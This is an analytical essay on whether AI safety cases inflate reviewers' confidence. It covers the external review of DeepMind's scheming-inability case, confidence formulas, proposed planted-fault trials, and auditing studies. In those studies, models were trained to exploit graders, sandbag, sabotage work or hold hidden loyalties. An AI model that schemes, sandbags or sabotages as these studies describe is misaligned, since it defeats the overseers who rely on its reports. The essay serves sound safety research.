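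Before the structured work began, each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. Barrett and colleagues report in an appendix that many of the concerns they later developed were "immediately evident" at this stage, at least once they had pooled everyone's notes. They could already see that the case was incomplete, and they add that if they had been working closely with DeepMind, they could have rejected it quickly on grounds they discovered very early.

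The structured stage probably did not change the reviewers' verdict. It mainly helped them organise their first doubts and find details that a quick reading would likely miss. For example, they followed up DeepMind's citations and found that a paper cited to show why situational awareness matters also describes failures that don't require it. They also compared the tests one by one, mapped ways the model could cause harm, and built three arguments against DeepMind's conclusion.

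When the reviewers returned to their first notes at the end, they also found four significant points that nobody had developed during six weeks of structured work. One was that DeepMind treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, although a model might have it in part. Another was that DeepMind presented the case as an argument about inability but relied on human oversight to complete it. The reviewers might have pursued these points with more time, but the fixed set of tasks may also have drawn their attention elsewhere.

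The review can't show how much the method contributed, because nobody spent four person-months on the same case without Assurance 2.0. The reviewers had also studied the method in the week before their first reading, so even that reading was partly structured. They already knew the final results when they judged what had been "evident", and they did not publish a count of their first doubts.

The reviewers with more experience in AI, AI evaluation and safety work found more problems on the first reading. This is weak evidence because there were only six reviewers, but it fits the medical experiments in which giving people the right knowledge helped more than asking them to think again. A company might gain more from choosing experienced reviewers than from choosing a particular method.

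Two reviewers tried a formal technique for weighing the evidence, which was to estimate how much more likely each result would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They said that this made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the outputs were "not directly useful". They published verbal ratings instead of numbers because the probabilities were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They still recommend the exercise to reviewers who have time. As with planning tools, though, a user's feeling that an exercise helped is poor evidence that it did.

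Nobody recorded how sure the reviewers were, before and after the structured work, that the case was inadequate. People who spend three months trying to find flaws in an argument could become overconfident in their criticism too.

### Calculating confidence in the main claim

Some researchers have tried to replace phrases such as "almost certainly" with a calculated probability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies two formulas from Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. Both start with a probability for each sub-claim that the main claim depends on.

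The first formula multiplies the probabilities, which is correct if the sub-claims are independent. With ten sub-claims at 95% each, confidence in the main claim is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

The second formula adds up the doubts. Each of the ten sub-claims has a 5% chance of being false, so the total doubt is 50% and the main claim has at least a 50% chance of being true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues list independence among the formula's assumptions, but the formula holds without it, because the chance that at least one sub-claim is false can never exceed the sum of the separate chances.

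The right answer depends on how the sub-claims fail:

| Pattern of failure | Chance that all ten sub-claims are true |
|---|---|
| Never more than one false at a time | 50% |
| Independent | 60% |
| All true or all false together | 95% |

A reader who sees ten sub-claims, each 95% certain, may become 95% sure of the conclusion, but that confidence is right only for the case in the last row.

The cyberattack example shows how quickly confidence can fall when claims are combined. The main claim was that a company would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. For illustration, Barrett, Fox and colleagues gave a 60% chance that monitoring would detect every such attack within a day, 90% that staff would then update the safety case within five days, and 80% that the company would take the model offline within one more day. Four more claims justified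 the steps of the argument, and multiplying all seven probabilities gave about 20%. The seven doubts added up to more than 100%, so the second formula gave a minimum confidence of zero.

Each of the fragment's seven parts would have to be about 99.3% certain for the whole fragment to reach 95%, and a full safety case has many more parts.

Being 95% sure that a safety case's argument is sound may be far from enough to justify its conclusion. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case in which the developer must show that the yearly chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that the argument for this is sound, and thinks the yearly chance would be one in 1,000 if the argument were unsound. The overall chance is then about 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000. That is 500 times the limit, and almost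 all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

The formulas give the chance that every step holds, but a system can be safe even if one step is false, so a low result does not mean that the system is dangerous. A case can also offer alternative routes to the same conclusion, as DeepMind's did. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If these judgments are independent, there is a 96% chance that it lacks at least one.

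But the reader must also believe that a model would need both abilities to cause severe harm. If she is 80% sure of that, her confidence in the whole argument is about 77%. If the two sets of tests share a weakness, such as a model deliberately underperforming on both, the second route may add nothing, which would lower her confidence to 64%. The reviewers objected to DeepMind's either-or step partly because a model with only one of the abilities might still cause severe harm.

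### Missing claims and uncertain inputs

Adding a claim to a list of necessary claims lowers the calculated confidence unless the new claim is certain. Suppose the ten-part case gains an eleventh sub-claim, that the list of hazards is complete, with a confidence of 80%. Confidence in the whole case drops from 60% to 48%, although nothing about the system has changed. Omitting the sub-claim gives the higher number because it is equivalent to assuming that the list is certain to be complete.

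The formulas therefore give more thorough cases lower confidence figures. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest raising the result by hand when a case takes many small, well-justified steps. That may be fair, but the final figure then depends on how much the case's author chooses to raise it. Bloomfield and Rushby advise using such calculations mainly for less critical systems.

The inputs to AI safety cases are mostly expert judgments, some of them about questions that tests can't settle, such as whether executives would take a profitable model offline within a day. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster. If her predictions of sun have been right 19 times out of 20, listeners can be 95% confident in the next one. Safety cases for frontier AI have no comparable record to support a figure of 95%.

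As a substitute, the team tried a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The team gave the copies roles such as economist or policy analyst, asked each for a probability, showed them one another's answers and repeated this for up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. Its forecasts were also less extreme, which can help calibration without improving resolution, the ability to distinguish events that happen from those that don't.

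The panel then estimated the probability of eight defeaters in the cyberattack case. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, while the estimate that a model would scheme its way past extra training was 19%. When the team ran the procedure ten times, the estimates typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* presents this consistency as an advantage, but consistency shows only that the method is repeatable. Copies of one model share the same knowledge and make the same mistakes, and showing them each other's answers pushes them towards agreement. A current model might forecast much better than GPT-4o-mini, but 50 copies of it would still not be independent experts. Nobody has checked the eight estimates against what happened.

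### Are safety cases worth writing?

Defenders of safety cases put more weight on the reasoning than on the final number. Buhl and colleagues argue that writing out an argument exposes gaps, shows what would follow if a safeguard stopped working, and helps people find where they disagree. The DeepMind review supports the first point. Reviewers could attack the comparison with employees because DeepMind had written it down. If the company had only announced that it was almost certain, they would not have seen this weak premise.

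Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge the criticism that safety cases give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. They add that reviewers in a regulatory system would have to rely on judgment, so inadequate cases might sometimes pass.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan think that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without enough of the engineering behind it. Engineers reduce an aircraft engine's hazards throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument that it is safe. AI developers tend to start the case when the model is finished and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. Feakins and his co-authors also criticise a published case that links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses "no risk" of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument to connect them.

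People often justify AI safety cases by pointing to the record of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. That record lends little support if AI companies leave out most of what engineers in those industries do. A review by Habli and other colleagues also found that the record is thin. Following established practice more closely might produce better arguments, but nobody has shown that it would make judgments about AI more accurate.

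Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases harm how people think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and his co-authors reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risks throughout development. Both sides want similar evidence, but they disagree about whether people can collect it fairly while building an argument that their own system is safe. Nancy Leveson had the same worry about safety cases in engineering.

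A more pessimistic view is that companies probably won't manage to write convincing cases for much more capable systems in time. Suppose a company wants to keep the chance of catastrophe below 0.25%, but its best evidence leaves a 3% chance that its model is scheming and would cause one. It would need further evidence strong enough to cut that chance by a factor of about 12. Gathering it may take many years, and a company may not wait while its rivals carry on.

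This prediction about companies could prove wrong if AI systems speed up the research enough. If it is right, a company would deploy its model whether or not the argument was sound, so outsiders could learn almost nothing about safety from the existence of a safety case. They would have to judge the evidence themselves, and a report that listed the known risks might serve them better.

### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

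The reviewers needed about four person-months to work out what DeepMind's argument supported. An executive who has only an afternoon to read it may notice only that the diagram is tidy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good safety case used to be enough to show that its writers understood the system, but that this is becoming less true as companies work faster and use AI to generate documents.

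Safety cases can suffer from "pathological coherence", where a case seems consistent because its authors left out awkward facts or played down disagreement. For example, an author may admit a doubt in one section and ignore it in the conclusion. A reader who takes consistency as a sign of truth could become more confident because of the omissions.

They propose that the decision-maker write a short statement claiming to understand the case well enough to decide. In it, the decision-maker lists which parts they can explain, which parts they are taking on trust and why, and what they don't understand. For each gap, they say whether the decision depends on it. For instance, an executive may not need to know how a test works, but should not approve a model based on an assumption they can't follow.

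The proposal also includes tests of understanding, such as defending the case without AI assistance or responding to a plausible but flawed argument written by an AI system. The team applied the method to a fictional robotics company deciding whether to use an AI coding agent, and to the argument that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. It found that the analysis led to changes in the robotics company's system and safety argument. The team has not yet checked whether the tests measure understanding by trying them on decision-makers. If they don't, an executive could learn the expected answers, sign the statement and reassure a board that understands the argument no better.

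## How could the effect be detected in AI safety work?

Catastrophes are too rare for the most direct test of safety cases, which would be to compare how many catastrophes are caused by AI models that companies released with a safety case and by models they released without one. Even if every release carried a 1% risk, 300 releases would pass without a catastrophe about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Statisticians generalize this as the rule of three. After n independent trials without an event, the risk per trial could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 1% for 300 releases.

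An executive who puts the risk at 1 in 100 and another who puts it at 1 in 10,000 could therefore both cite the same 300 releases. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean releases. That figure holds only if every release is equally risky, but each new generation of models can do more than the last.

Comparing two procedures would also take thousands of releases. If safety cases cut the risk of catastrophe per release from 1% to 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 releases with safety cases and 4,700 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 70 of those releases would lead to a catastrophe.

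Researchers need smaller claims whose answers somebody knows or will soon learn, such as whether a document contains a planted error, whether a model has a flaw that its trainers deliberately gave it, or whether outside testers will get past a safeguard within a month. People who judge such claims well may still misjudge the risk of catastrophe. But if a procedure makes people overconfident about claims that can be checked, researchers have little reason to trust the confidence it produces about claims that can't.

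### A trial with planted faults

Suppose researchers prepare 40 files, each describing an AI system and the evidence that it is safe for a stated use, such as fixing code on a company's servers. In half of the files, they plant an error that would undermine the conclusion, known as a seeded fault. For instance, the key test results might come from an older version of the model.

The faults that researchers plant should resemble the ones engineers make. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* describes a review of three safety arguments that found 45 fallacies. In 16 the reasons did not fit the claim, in 10 the language was ambiguous, and in 5 the writers had left out key evidence. Researchers could plant these kinds of faults in similar proportions.

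They also need to know that the other 20 files are sound. Otherwise, a reviewer who finds a real error that nobody planted would lose marks for it. Independent experts should check every file first. In the experiment with software students reported in *An Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2019), three independent researchers checked that the 13 planted defects were representative.

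The researchers then randomly assign reviewers to three groups:

- **Safety case:** Reviewers receive the evidence arranged as claims and arguments, and search it for defeaters.
- **Plain notes:** Reviewers receive the same evidence as ordinary text and assess it however they like.
- **Sham procedure:** Reviewers receive the plain notes and a form that takes as long to complete as the safety case. It asks them to record the date of each test, sort the evidence by type, rate the clarity of each page and sign at the end. None of these steps should help them find a fault.

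The sham procedure lets researchers separate the effect of the argument from the effects of hard work and official-looking paperwork. If they compared safety cases only with plain notes, they could not tell which of these had changed people's confidence.

Each reviewer judges eight files, four of them faulty. They read a one-page summary of each file and state the probability that it is sound, then carry out the review and state the probability again. Researchers should tell reviewers that half of the files are faulty. Otherwise, a reviewer who guesses the proportion wrongly will look badly calibrated for reasons unrelated to the procedure. However, reviewers who expect faults will probably search harder than they would at work.

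Here is how three imaginary reviewers would score:

| Reviewer | Faulty files flagged | Sound files flagged | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every file, 90% sure | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 0.41 |
| Approves every file, 90% sure | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 0.41 |
| Rejects two faulty files, 90% sure, and approves the rest, 80% sure | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 82.5% | 75% | 7.5 points | 0.18 |

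Reviewers who distrust everything score no better than reviewers who trust everything, and both score worse than reviewers who answer 50% every time. Reviewers should also have to name the fault, so that a lucky rejection does not count as finding it.

The half-and-half mix matters because most files in a real company may be sound. If 95% of them were, someone who approved every file without reading it would be right 95% of the time.

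Reviewers will probably miss many of the faults. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which a journal planted nine major errors in medical papers and sent the papers to 607 peer reviewers, who found 2.6 of the errors (29%) on average. Suppose AI safety reviewers find faults at the same rate and raise no false alarms, and that half the files they review contain one fault and the rest none. A reviewer who finds nothing in a file should then be only 58% sure that it is sound. If reviewers say 85% after finishing the safety case, the procedure has raised their confidence far more than it should.

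### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose individual reviewers' confidence-accuracy gaps have a standard deviation of 20 points, and researchers want to detect a 10-point difference between two groups' average gaps. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 / 10)² ≈ 63

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Three groups would need 189 people in total. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 250 people per group.

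The standard deviation depends heavily on how many files each person judges. If reviewers are right 60% of the time, luck alone spreads their scores on eight files by about 17 points. Real differences between people of about 10 points would raise the standard deviation to 20. If each person judged one file, the standard deviation would be about 50 points, and each group would need about 390 people.

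The formula also covers only one comparison. Comparing all three pairs of groups makes a false positive more likely, and correcting for this with a stricter threshold would raise the required sample size to about 84 per group.

Even 189 qualified reviewers may be hard to find, and at two hours a file they would need about 3,000 hours in total. The researchers could instead have each reviewer judge some files with the safety case and others with the plain notes, which cancels out lasting differences between reviewers. A study with about 48 reviewers, each judging 16 files, could then detect the 10-point difference. But reviewers who have just spent hours looking for defeaters may keep looking for them in the plain notes, which would hide part of the safety case's effect.

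Two-hour files also limit what the trial can show, because they are too short to include some of the faults that outside reviewers found in DeepMind's safety case.

### Reading the result

With 63 people per group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups' average gaps is about 7 points. If the average gap is 10 points wider with safety cases than with plain notes, the true difference is probably between 3 and 17 points, which would support the hypothesis. If the average gap is the same in both groups, that would rule out a widening of 10 points but not one of 5. A narrower gap with safety cases would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, at least for this kind of file.

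The sham group helps to explain a positive result. If the gap between confidence and accuracy widens as much in the sham group as in the safety-case group, the likely cause is effort or appearance. If it widens only in the safety-case group, the cause is more likely to be the argument itself. Safety cases could also raise confidence and accuracy equally while the sham raises only confidence. In that case, the extra confidence from the useful part of the procedure would be justified.

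Researchers could then give each finished review to a manager who has not seen the file, ask the manager to state a probability too, and score that probability separately.

Either side could bias such a trial. A company might supply faults that its own safety-case template makes easy to spot, while a critic might test a clumsy safety case that no engineer would defend. An independent group should therefore plant the faults, and people who favour safety cases should approve the safety cases being tested. The researchers should also choose their main measure in advance. Otherwise, they could report whichever measure suited them, whether faults found, false alarms, the Brier score or the gap between confidence and accuracy.

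### Experiments with wrong advice

Several studies of people working with AI already contain parts of this design. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

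The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Wrong advice can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, but these figures don't measure whether the radiologists' confidence fell too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also pushed accuracy below its baseline.

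Researchers could copy the ten correct suggestions by giving reviewers several sound files before the first faulty one, since a safety team usually works with a long record of approvals that caused no obvious trouble.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) came closer to the full trial in *Confirmation bias*, because they asked people for probabilities before and after using an AI system. In their first study, 192 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers and could chat with GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants first had to read the model's arguments for both answers. This gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

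In the second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online, and one group also received structured research guidance that the model had written. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones, so structure cannot fully explain the increase. The study had no sham guidance, which would have helped show whether the content of the guidance mattered.

Recchia and colleagues also point out that a method for overseeing AI should do better than accepting every answer. In the first study, someone who did that would have been right 75% of the time. Similarly, a safety review should do better than approving everything.

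A procedure can also be tested without planting anything, if experts can agree on the right answers. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial each checked one paper with an online tool based on a reporting checklist. Judged against two specialists' answers, they correctly assessed an average of 6.4 of nine aspects of the reporting, compared with 5.0 for the journals' usual peer review. Structure was again associated with better accuracy, but the tool's users had also completed a training module, and the comparison did not measure confidence.

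### Sham AI assistance

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) tested how people react to AI help that does not exist. They ran two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, in which participants solved word puzzles. Those who believed an AI was adapting the task to them expected to do better, and still thought afterwards that they had.

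In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried to lower these expectations. They had 64 people identify letters that flashed on a screen, 200 times with a supposed AI and 200 times without. About half heard that the system was reliable and improved performance, and the others heard that it was unreliable and made performance worse. Both groups expected to do better with the system. An online study with 95 people confirmed that the negative description did not lower expectations. Warning reviewers that a safety procedure may not work therefore might not make them less sure.

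People also performed slightly better when they thought the AI was on, apparently because they took in information faster. A sham safety procedure might likewise improve reviewers' accuracy by making them more attentive, and researchers running a trial without a sham group would credit that improvement to the safety case. In FCAI's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, similarly warns that many studies in his field may have been skewed in favour of AI systems.

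Kloft and colleagues asked people how many of the 200 letters they expected to identify correctly, and asked again afterwards. Comparing those estimates with the actual scores shows how far off people were over a whole session, but not whether they knew which of their answers were wrong.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, did ask about each answer, and used a real AI system. They had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. On average, participants got 13 right and thought they had got 16.5 right, an overestimate of about 18 percentage points. They answered three more questions correctly than people in an earlier study who worked without AI. But the study didn't randomly assign anyone to work alone, so it can't show how much of the overestimate came from using AI.

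### Searching for a hidden flaw

AI researchers have also planted faults in models and asked auditors to find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a model what automated graders reward and trained it to do those things, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it did not belong. Three teams that could examine the model's training data found the cause after 1.5, 10 and 31 hours. A fourth team, which could only send the model messages, failed after more than 70 hours.

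To succeed, teams had to explain the cause and identify more than 90% of the model's 52 learned biases. But the only model in the exercise was flawed, so the exercise could not measure how often teams would wrongly report a flaw in a sound one.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors on sound models as well as on models that sandbag, meaning that they hide their abilities by doing badly on tests. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared two sandbagging models and three sound ones, and gave some of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to provoke false alarms. After 160 hours of work, the auditors had judged only one of the five models correctly. They had accused all three sound models of sandbagging and were willing to release only one model, which was a sandbagger. After another 80 hours, in which they could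 also retrain the models, they judged two of the five correctly.

The auditors stated a probability for every model, but the rules probably distorted their answers, which makes them an unreliable test of overconfidence. To win, auditors had to give each flawed model at least 90% and each sound one no more than 50%, so an auditor who was 70% sure a model was flawed had a reason to say 90%. The Brier score would penalize that exaggeration. Lower scores are better, and an auditor with a 70% chance of being right can expect 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.25 by saying 90%.

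*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result at Anthropic. One researcher, using an automated auditing tool, had two hours to examine five models, three trained to sabotage the company's work and two that were not. He judged all five correctly. The tool's summary and scores alone would have exposed only one of the three.

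The test was easier because the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did. Five judgments by one person also can't establish calibration, because someone who is right 80% of the time would get all five right about a third of the time.

None of these three exercises compared auditors who followed a fixed procedure with auditors who worked as they liked. Researchers could now do so easily, because *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. A trial could mix some of these with models that have no hidden behaviour and give the same set to teams using different procedures. The teams would need the same mix of flaws because Sheshadri and colleagues found that some training methods produce flaws that are much harder to find.

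### Measuring confidence inside a company

AI companies could also collect evidence during their normal work. Three methods would suit them:

| Method | Result that supports the hypothesis | Result that counts against it | How staff could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded predictions | Staff are surer after the full procedure but right no more often | Accuracy rises at least as much as confidence | Predict easy things, or settle unclear results in their own favour |
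| Independent teams | Teams using the procedure state narrower ranges but disagree as much as other teams | Disagreement shrinks at least as much as the ranges | Confer beforehand, or recruit people who think alike |
| Probabilities before and after each stage | Confidence in safety keeps rising, but later probabilities score no better | Probabilities fall about as often as they rise, and later ones score better | Report the figure that managers want |

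Staff could record probabilities for events they will soon be able to check, such as whether a model will pass half of a new set of hacking tasks or whether its monitors will log a minor security incident within 90 days. A coin toss would decide whether they made each prediction after the full procedure or after a short briefing.

With 200 predictions of each kind and about 70% of them right, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about 9 percentage points, so this method would detect only large effects. The margin would be wider if many predictions concerned the same model, since one misjudgment could make them all wrong. Someone outside the team should choose the questions and write down how to settle them before any results arrive.

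Comparing estimates from independent teams is useful when nobody knows the right answer, as in the exercise at the ammonia plant. If one team estimates a 2% chance that a model would help an untrained person carry out a serious cyberattack and another estimates 40%, at least one of them is off by 19 percentage points or more.

Companies can test the teams' confidence in the same way. Teams could estimate quantities such as the number of attacks that will get past a filter, and give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the answer. Two teams' ranges for the same quantity should then overlap at least 80% of the time. If they overlap much less often, the ranges are too narrow.

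This works only if the teams assess the same thing separately. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a step in which two reviewers each took one branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. That covers more of the argument, but it doesn't provide two independent judgments of either branch. A shared procedure can also make teams agree by leading them all to miss the same problems, so the company should occasionally include a model with a planted flaw.

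The third method is to ask reviewers, executives and board members how probable they think the same claim is before and after each stage, such as reading the test results, reading the safety case and hearing from outside evaluators. People with well-founded beliefs should not be able to predict which way the next stage will move them, because they should already have made any change they could predict.

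Suppose leaders estimate, for each of 40 models, the probability that outside testers will fail to break its safeguards within a month. Their estimates average 80% before they read the safety cases and 92% afterward. If the safeguards hold for 32 models (80%), the first average was accurate and the safety cases made the leaders overconfident. If they hold for 37 (about 92%), the leaders were too cautious at first and the safety cases corrected them.

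Asking people the same question repeatedly could change their answers, because they may want to appear consistent or to show that the review has achieved something. The company could ask a different random group at each stage, so that nobody answers twice. Executives may also avoid writing down a 5% chance of disaster because the figure could later appear in a lawsuit or a newspaper. They might answer more honestly if an outside researcher collected the figures and published only the averages and scores.
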